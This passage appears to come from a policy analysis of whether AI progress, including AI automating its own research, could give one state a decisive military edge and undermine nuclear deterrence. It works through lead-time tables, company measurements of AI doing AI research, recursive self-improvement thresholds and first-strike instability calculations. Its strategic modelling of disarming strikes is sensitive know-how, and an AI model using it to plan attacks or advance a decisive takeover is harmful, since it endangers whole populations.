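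Whether the original argument or the retraction applies depends on how much of the speed-up only the leader gets. In the table, the leader's AI begins to improve ten times as fast as before, and part of that speed-up stays private. The rest reaches the follower at once through publications, leaks or copying. The follower starts eight months behind and gets the full speed-up when its own AI reaches the level at which the leader's speed-up began.

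| Share of the speed-up that stays private | Follower's speed at first | Lead in time after it catches up to that level | What the lead is worth in today's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 times today's | 8 months | 80 months |
| 90 per cent | 1.9 times | 4.2 months | 42 months |
| Half | 5.5 times | 1.5 months | 15 months |
| 10 per cent | 9.1 times | 0.9 months | 9 months |
| None | 10 times | 0.8 months | 8 months |

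The figure of 80 months in the first row therefore requires nearly perfect secrecy, with the channels described in section five almost completely closed. If only a tenth of the speed-up leaks, the lead loses almost half its value, and if half leaks, it is worth little more than a year.

The private share of progress is probably larger for a country than for a company. Much of the outside progress that helps any one American company comes from other American companies, and it might not reach China if they all became secretive. Christiano himself accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a single company could do it. Kokotajlo later guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably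 gain a decisive advantage. American companies together may well do more than 30 per cent.

The table also assumes that the follower eventually becomes as fast as the leader, which section six gives reason to doubt. Suppose the speed-up stays private and China has only enough compute to reach five times today's pace, while the United States reaches ten times. When China's AI takes off in month 8, the United States is 80 months of today's progress ahead. China then needs 16 months to reach the level the United States had in month 8, and the lag keeps growing.

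### When leads compound and when they erode

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models the same disagreement for whole economies. The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their computing hardware. Sytsma uses it to examine whether a temporary head start fades or grows after the leader's initial advantage ends.

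If better AI directly speeds up the leading bloc's AI research by more than imitation helps the follower, the gap in AI quality grows without limit. Even if imitation has the stronger effect, the gap can still grow through use. A bloc that uses AI more widely learns from the experience and improves its models, and better models encourage wider use.

Suppose imitation would close the gaps in quality and use by 20 per cent a year each if the two did not affect each other. When hardware is plentiful, the leader pulls away through this second loop if the strength of the effect of use on quality, multiplied by the strength of the effect of quality on use, is greater than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Two effects of 0.3 give 0.09, so the lead compounds, while two effects of 0.1 give 0.01 and the lead fades. When hardware is scarce, a third loop matters more, in which the leader spends its extra income on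 data centres, then uses more AI and earns still more.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, choosing the strengths of these effects at random. The table gives the results after 20 years for economies where investment responds quickly to new opportunities.

| Head start | Runs in which the gap closes | Runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
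|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 6 months | 20 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 12 months | 21 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 24 months | 22 per cent | 62 per cent |

In this model, the length of the head start has almost no effect on whether the gap closes, though it affects how large the gap becomes if it doesn't. A three-month lead grows if the feedback is strong enough, and a two-year lead disappears if it is not. This is a problem for the near-parity argument, which relies on the lead being short.

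The percentages are not probabilities, though, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew the self-reinforcing effect of AI quality evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs started with a positive value, which makes the gap grow. The top of that range also assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up from automated research after imitation and leaks, and Kokotajlo's two positions differ on this same uncertain quantity. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold income gap, 96 per cent had a positive value. The simulations show that AI research feeding on itself is by far the most important route to a runaway lead, but not how likely it is.

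They also measure income, and a rich country does not automatically become able to disarm a poor one, as Russia's example in section one shows. A summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, acknowledges that the model leaves out military power. It gives a median of about ten years to reach the hundredfold gap through self-reinforcing research, though some runs take only three. Most of those runs would leave a threatened state years to protect its forces. Its weaker economy would eventually put it at a military disadvantage, because the leader could afford more interceptors than it could counter with missiles and decoys.

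In the model, the follower does better if it acts early. When it waits until the leader's income is five times its own, strong measures to restrict the leader's technology and hardware prevent the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing research, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. A follower therefore has most reason to act early if AI speeds up AI research, and the evidence on whether it does comes largely from the companies doing that research.

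### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude worked at AL4 on 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude did not reach AL5 in any area.

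The method leaves a lot of room for error. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The company also has reasons to want a high figure, since it sells Claude and is asking governments to take fast AI progress seriously. It plans to let outside evaluators check important measurements.

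Even an accurate index would not measure the speed of research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90 per cent of the work instantly. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic already faces it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company now produces code faster than its staff can review it.

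Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August, with most of the increase after late July. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The company would hardly spend so much on tools it thought useless, but these figures don't measure how much research the tools produce.

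Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. In the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated their own gain from Claude at about fourfold. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an earlier controlled trial by METR researchers found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive in early 2025. The models have improved a great deal since that trial, but it is still a reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

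Direct tests of AI's ability to do research have had mixed results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than finding a new one. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

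In a harder test, METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, whose training volunteers had already made 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people had needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent speedup. The AI agents could spend up to $10,000 on compute but made only small contributions, according to the technology site The Decoder. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots helping with a harvest, whose speed in clearing the low branches is little evidence of how well they can pick the apples higher up.

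### Whether the feedback is strong enough

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply three quantities to try to calculate whether AI's help with research could make progress keep accelerating without more staff or compute.

1. The return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
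2. The gain in research effort from a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined score described in section four.
3. The gain in ECI points from better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is more than 1, so the second quantity has to exceed about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. At 15 per cent a point, research effort then roughly triples, which is enough for the next tripling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. At 9 per cent a point, effort rises only about 1.85-fold and the next tripling takes longer.

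Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was unclear. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's engineers say, the gain is 9 per cent a point. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only 4 per cent a point.

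The first quantity is just as uncertain. Their list of estimates includes one by Epoch's Anson Ho that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort only tripled a year, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their central estimate. But if the recent surge in spending on coding models means research effort has been growing faster too, the threshold would rise again. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

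Several things could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so extra AI researchers might have to wait for chips. Some better algorithms may help only in larger training runs. AI might also improve quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving much at others. This last limit matters a great deal for nuclear forces, because a method for finding Chinese submarines is hard to check.

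Speed also depends on how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model because a company has to train, test and deploy a better model before its researchers benefit. Suppose each cycle makes research 20 per cent faster. If a cycle takes four months, an eight-month lead is worth two cycles, and the leader's research is 1.44 times as fast as the follower's. If a cycle takes one month, the same lead is worth eight cycles, and the leader's research is 4.3 times as fast.

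The best evidence against a large speed-up so far is that the ECI has risen at a fairly steady pace since September 2024, even though AI's part in research has grown enormously. But a speed-up might be on its way, because AI's hacking skill has risen above its earlier trend, as section four describes, and the models that Claude helped to build in August would not appear in the index until later. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

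Even a temporary burst of faster AI progress could turn a lead of months into one worth years. If progress ran at three times today's speed for two years, an eight-month lead would be worth two years of progress at today's speed while the burst lasted. If the burst then ended because the easy improvements had run out, the follower would go through the same burst eight months later and the gap would shrink back. The leader would have to finish its weapons before that happened.

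### From faster research to finished weapons

Faster AI research makes a short lead more dangerous only if it also shortens the build-out. In section six's example, the build-out takes 24 months and countermeasures take 12, so the required lead is more than 12 months. If AI made both sides' work ten times as fast, those times would fall to 2.4 and 1.2 months, and a lead of more than 1.2 months would be enough. This makes Kokotajlo's retraction less reassuring, because the required lead shrinks along with the actual one.

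But factories and test ranges would speed up less than research. The table shows the lead needed if a given share of each side's work is physical and takes as long as it does now.

| Share of the work that is physical | AI doubles the speed of the rest | Triples it | Makes it ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 months |
| Half | 9 months | 8 months | 6.6 months |
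| Three quarters | 10.5 months | 10 months | 9.3 months |

With a tenfold speed-up in research, an eight-month lead is long enough for the build-out if half the work is physical, but not if three quarters is. Once more than two thirds of the work is physical, no research speed-up makes eight months enough. If 10 per cent of a tenfold speed-up leaks to the follower, the lead falls to 4.2 months, which is too short for a build-out that is half physical.

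A follower is safer still if it does not wait for better AI. With a tenfold speed-up and half the work physical, the leader finishes in 13.2 months. A rival that recognised the danger and started its countermeasures on the first day would finish them in 12 months, even at today's speed.

Weapons made entirely of software are the exception. An attack on a rival's command network needs few factories, so the first row of the table applies, and a leader with a tenfold speed-up would need a lead of only five or six weeks, which it could have even if half the speed-up leaked. But such an attack would probably only delay retaliation, for the reasons given in section two, and the leader would still need sensors and interceptors, which take much longer to build.

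## Whether equal AI means that both deterrents survive

Two countries with equally good AI might both lose the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If AI made hidden nuclear forces easy to find, each country could destroy most of the other's weapons by attacking first. Because their AI was equal, neither country could threaten the other safely, but they couldn't count on retaliating either. The near-parity argument therefore needs a reason to think that forces will stay hidden, as well as evidence that the gap in AI is small.

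This distinction is older than AI. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, criticised Americans who had reacted to Sputnik, the first satellite, by trying to match Soviet weapons. He argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterring an attack takes "a capability to strike second". A retaliatory force has to operate safely in peacetime, survive the attack, receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. A country could equal its rival's technology and still fail at any of these steps.

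Wohlstetter cited a journalist who thought that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even a bomber in a very strong shelter would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack by those missiles. His fears about the early 1960s proved exaggerated because the Soviet Union then had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. But his point that matching an enemy's weapons does not guarantee deterrence still applies.

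### The four cases

AI could favour either hiding nuclear forces or finding them, and the two rivals could be equal or unequal in AI, which gives four cases.

| | Rivals equal in AI | One rival well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding wins | Both can retaliate | Both can retaliate |
| Finding wins | Each could disarm the other by striking first | Only the leader could disarm its rival |

If nuclear forces can stay hidden even from a rival with better AI, deterrence does not require equal AI. But if AI lets countries find each other's forces, equality puts both deterrents at risk, rather than only that of the country with weaker AI.

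In an essay first published in 1960 and reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a threat to both deterrents is dangerous. An advantage in striking first, he wrote, "even if common to both sides, increases the likelihood of war". Even if neither government wants a war, each may attack because it fears that the other is about to.

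*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* expresses this as a formula. Let D₁ be the damage that state A could do by striking first and D₂ the damage it could do in retaliation, and let d₁ and d₂ be the same quantities for state B. Instability is (D₁ − D₂) × (d₁ − d₂), so it is high only if both states could do much more damage by striking first than by retaliating.

In the table, either state could destroy 100 cities by striking first, and the figures for retaliation are invented. State A is the leader in the unequal cases. The last two columns show how likely a state must think an attack is before it expects to lose fewer cities by striking first than by waiting. A state that strikes first suffers the other side's retaliation, while a state that waits loses 100 cities with probability p, or 100p on average. If the other side could destroy only five cities in retaliation, striking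 first means a smaller expected loss once p exceeds 5 per cent.

| Case | Cities A could destroy in retaliation | Cities B could destroy in retaliation | Instability | A strikes first above | B strikes first above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding wins, equal | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Hiding wins, A ahead | 90 | 70 | 300 | 70% | 90% |
| Finding wins, equal | 5 | 5 | 9,025 | 5% | 5% |
| Finding wins, A ahead | 90 | 5 | 950 | 5% | 90% |

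If two equal states can each find the other's hidden weapons, a one-in-twenty chance of attack would be enough to make striking first look like the lesser evil. Each government would also know that the other was making the same calculation, which would make an attack seem more likely. Real governments consider more than how many of their own cities they would lose, and a state that could launch on warning would lose less by waiting. But the calculation shows how a false alarm could start a war between two countries that both wanted peace.

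By this measure, a disarming capability that only one side has is far less unstable than one that both have, so *The Strategic Nuclear Balance* classes the years of the American nuclear monopoly as stable. The measure leaves out the possibility that the side with the capability might attack, or threaten to, for gain. If nuclear forces can be found despite efforts to hide them, people who mainly fear domination by one country would therefore prefer equality, but people who mainly fear nuclear war might not.

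Several writers expect hiding to win out over detection. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that technologies of misdirection were frustrating the long-standing American hope of seeing everything on the battlefield. In their full article for War on the Rocks, they imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would feed an enemy misleading information. Geist has also argued that some of the search problems may be impossible to compute, even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he might not go that far.

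The Modern War Institute essay predicts that the advantage from AI will alternate between the side searching for weapons and the side hiding them. Underwater drones could help the hider, for example, by imitating a missile submarine and drawing hunters away from the real one. If the essay is right, two rivals with equal AI might both have safe deterrents one year and exposed ones a few years later. The advantage could also differ between weapons, since an attacker already knows where the silos are but not where the submarines are.

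### How good a defender's AI has to be

Winter-Levy thinks that a threatened state can often protect its forces without frontier AI (section one). It could use netting and decoy launchers, shoot down satellites in a crisis to create gaps in coverage, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

Faster trucks, one of his examples, would help by enlarging the area a mobile launcher could reach before a missile arrives. Suppose an attacker sees a launcher just before firing a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area would more than double, to about 2,830 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures, but the launcher gains from its extra speed whichever side has the better AI.

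The attacker can respond with faster missiles. According to Pimpale, a missile fired from a submarine on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. The slower launcher could cover less than seven kilometres in that time, so the area where it could be would shrink to about 140 square kilometres. Better AI would help the attacker most if it could track the launcher continuously and redirect the missile in flight. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks relying on this would put a lot of faith in uncertain technologies.

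Equality in AI probably matters most for command networks. If an attacker's AI can find software flaws that the defender's AI misses, the defender cannot repair them. The defender could rely more on old, unnetworked equipment, but it would not know which of its modern systems were unsafe. Winter-Levy expects states to use AI to strengthen their cyber defences and thinks it is an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

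Pimpale is much less hopeful about a state that has fallen behind. He accepts that it could protect itself for a while by building more silos, submarines and mobile launchers and raising its alert level, but he expects the cost-exchange ratio to turn against it. The state could also try to sabotage the leader's AI, but Pimpale thinks this would work only early on. It could propose a treaty, but the leader would have little reason to sign.

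His case is strongest against expensive countermeasures such as silos and weakest against cheap ones such as netting and decoys. It also requires one side to have better AI, since equally good AI would leave the cost ratio unchanged. But an unchanged ratio protects a deterrent only where it already favoured the deterrent's owner, as it does when missiles compete with interceptors. In 1958 Wohlstetter described a case where it favoured the attacker, because an additional bomber base cost far more to build and run than the extra weapon an enemy needed to attack it. Equal AI would have made both cheaper without making it worthwhile to build more bases.

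### Gains that a rival cannot see

In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters and detected the first Soviet atomic test. The Modern War Institute essay recounts that some senior American officials still would not believe their nuclear monopoly was over until they saw other evidence. The essay points out that no such filter will detect a rival's first superintelligence. A state could therefore think it was equal when it was behind, or the reverse.

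As section one noted, new military uses of AI would also be hard to see if they involved only better analysis of existing data. These hidden gains are especially dangerous because they reduce the doubts that make an attacker hesitate. Better analysis of satellite images, for example, makes an attacker more confident that its strike will work, while the defender learns nothing. Wohlstetter warned his readers not to "confuse our uncertainty with his", since an attacker who knows how accurate its missiles are will not be deterred by its victim's uncertainty about them.

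Construction, by contrast, alerts the rival and still leaves the attacker unsure whether its new interceptors will stop real warheads. A state could also combine the two kinds of gain by openly launching radar satellites to track ordinary trucks while secretly training its AI to pick out missile launchers in the same images.

Equal AI would help a state guard against hidden gains in its rival's ability to find its weapons. The state could photograph its own launchers from space and test whether its AI could find them. If the AI found them, the state should assume that its rival's AI could too. If the state's AI were eight months behind, it might miss launchers that the rival's AI could already find. The test would be less reliable for submarines, because each side has different recordings and might not know what the other had collected.

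Defenders can hide improvements as well. A new kind of decoy works best if the attacker doesn't know how it works, but it deters only if the attacker suspects that it exists. According to the Modern War Institute essay, this uncertainty might lead states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but it might also make them less tempted to strike first because neither side could trust what it saw.

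### A close race

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a race with a two-month American lead is the strongest argument that near-equality would itself be dangerous. In *Situational Awareness*, he expects new inventions to keep upsetting deterrence, including weapons of mass destruction far more powerful than today's and missile defences good enough to neutralise a nuclear deterrent. He expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous", at least initially.

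If each side fields one such weapon a year, and each weapon gives its owner a two-month advantage before the other side adapts, one side or the other would be exposed for up to four months a year, even though neither was ever far ahead. Such exposure requires states to get weapons from design into service very quickly. If a countermeasure takes less time to field than the weapon does, and the difference is greater than the AI lead, no window opens, however many weapons the two sides invent. Aschenbrenner's forecast is therefore more plausible for cyberattacks than for orbital interceptors.

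He recommends a two-year American lead that would end in an offer to China once it was clear that the United States would win. China would promise to respect limits on dangerous technology, and the United States would leave it alone and share the benefits of superintelligence. But a long lead could cause a crisis before the offer came, because China might try sabotage if it expected to lose, especially if it believed its deterrent was about to disappear.

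An agreement might be easier between equals. Pimpale thinks arms-control treaties have worked only when both sides bore similar burdens, so he doubts that a side with a clear lead would sign one. Schelling thought rivals could cooperate without trusting each other, because both gain if neither can launch a successful surprise attack. He suggested that both sides might give up certain kinds of surveillance to keep missiles on railway trains hidden. A modern version could limit the radar satellites that track mobile launchers.

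Schelling also saw how quickly such an agreement could become outdated. A satellite that gives both sides warning of an attack might, a year later, help one of them choose its targets. A limit on satellites would not stop either side from analysing its existing images better, and neither side could easily check what the other was doing with its computers.

Aschenbrenner thinks any arms-control agreement in a tight race would be extremely unstable. The Cold War agreements of the 1980s left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building more. He argues that a country that secretly broke an AI agreement could gain such an advantage within months. This depends on his claim that a lead of months could be decisive, which is poorly supported for nuclear forces (section three). But a government that believed the claim would be reluctant to sign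 even if it were false.

### When fear of an edge is enough

Nuclear rivals may react to a disarming capability before anyone has built it. Pimpale expects that if they think AI could weaken their deterrents, they will have reasons to expand their arsenals, decide more quickly and rely more on launching on warning. They would also have reasons to contest each other's satellites and target each other's AI and chip industries. He expects the technology to exist by the mid-2030s, but rivals could start to fear it much sooner.

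Sputnik is a precedent, since it alarmed the United States even though the Soviet Union did not have the advantage that Americans feared. Wohlstetter noted that the United States had sped up its bomber and missile programmes after the launch, and many Americans went on to fear a "missile gap" that turned out to be in their own favour.

Some of the measures that make a deterrent harder to destroy also make it more dangerous. Winter-Levy gives two examples. States could drive mobile launchers faster, which makes accidents more likely, or communicate with them less often, which gives an enemy fewer signals to intercept. Giving more people the authority to launch, a step described in section three, carries a similar risk. So even if every state restored its second strike in time, the risk of accidental war could rise.

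Small changes in that risk add up over time. Nobody knows the real figures, but if the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over 30 years would be about 3 per cent. If fear of a rival's AI raised the annual chance to 1 per cent, the chance over 30 years would be about 26 per cent.

Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second strike affects how it uses AI in its nuclear forces. A confident state can keep people in charge and wait for reliable systems, while one that fears losing its second strike may automate its early warning or delegate the decision to launch because it thinks it has no time. In 1983 the Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. An officer who trusted an AI system too much might report such an attack as real.

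Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt his prediction that fear leads to riskier choices. Armed forces want their weapons to work and don't like giving up control of them, so they are likely to be cautious about automating the decision to launch. AI might also detect a real launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. He acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question, since states have only begun to use AI in their nuclear forces. His prediction is plausible, but so far it is a theory.

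He thinks the risk is greatest early on, when people tend to believe that a new technology works better than it does. A leader might trust a submarine-finding system that misses boats, while a rival leader fears the same system and puts missiles on higher alert. Equal AI would not remove this danger, because both sides could be overconfident about the same technology.

### Russia, China and unequal arsenals

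The near-parity argument is about the United States and China. Russia has the largest nuclear stockpile of the three but no company near the frontier of AI, so its deterrent would be the first to fail if deterrence required parity in AI. However, a large arsenal can partly make up for weak AI. If an attacker destroyed 95 per cent of the usable warheads in both China and Russia, China would have 31 left and Russia 220. Russia would still have 44 if its weaker AI allowed the attacker to destroy 99 per cent.

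Equal AI would not make the American and Chinese deterrents equally safe. If each side could destroy 95 per cent of the other's warheads, the United States would have 185 left, six times as many as China. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) approached limits on missile numbers by first asking how many would have to survive an attack. If China wanted 50 warheads to survive and expected to lose 95 per cent, it would need 1,000, about as many as the Pentagon expects it to have by 2030. If it expected to lose 98 per cent, it would need 2,500.

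China could also use decoys and covered roads to increase the share of its warheads that would survive an attack. Raising that share from 5 to 10 per cent would leave as many warheads as doubling the arsenal. But if the attacker found a way to track every submarine, extra warheads would help only if they were not on submarines.

Russia also affects what the United States could do to China. An attack with two warheads on each of China's 475 intercontinental launchers would use 950 of the roughly 1,770 warheads that the United States keeps on missiles or at operational bases. That would leave about 820 to deter Russia, which has around 1,800 ready. The United States could bring more out of storage, but that would take time and might warn China. A defence system that the United States built against China could also threaten Russia, which would have reason to respond even if American and Chinese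 AI were exactly equal.

Russia has been more willing than the other two to automate its nuclear forces. According to the Modern War Institute essay, it is the only country so far to show willingness to deploy fully autonomous nuclear-armed systems, partly because of lingering doubts about whether its deterrent is credible. Horowitz predicts similar behavior from states that feel vulnerable, including North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

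Nuclear weapons already protect North Korea and Russia from much richer rivals. Winter-Levy points out that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. If its rivals have better AI, a poorer nuclear state may take more risks with its weapons before it loses the ability to retaliate.

The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Russia's position is more ambiguous. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, all three countries are rapidly adding AI to their nuclear systems without agreeing on what human control means in practice.
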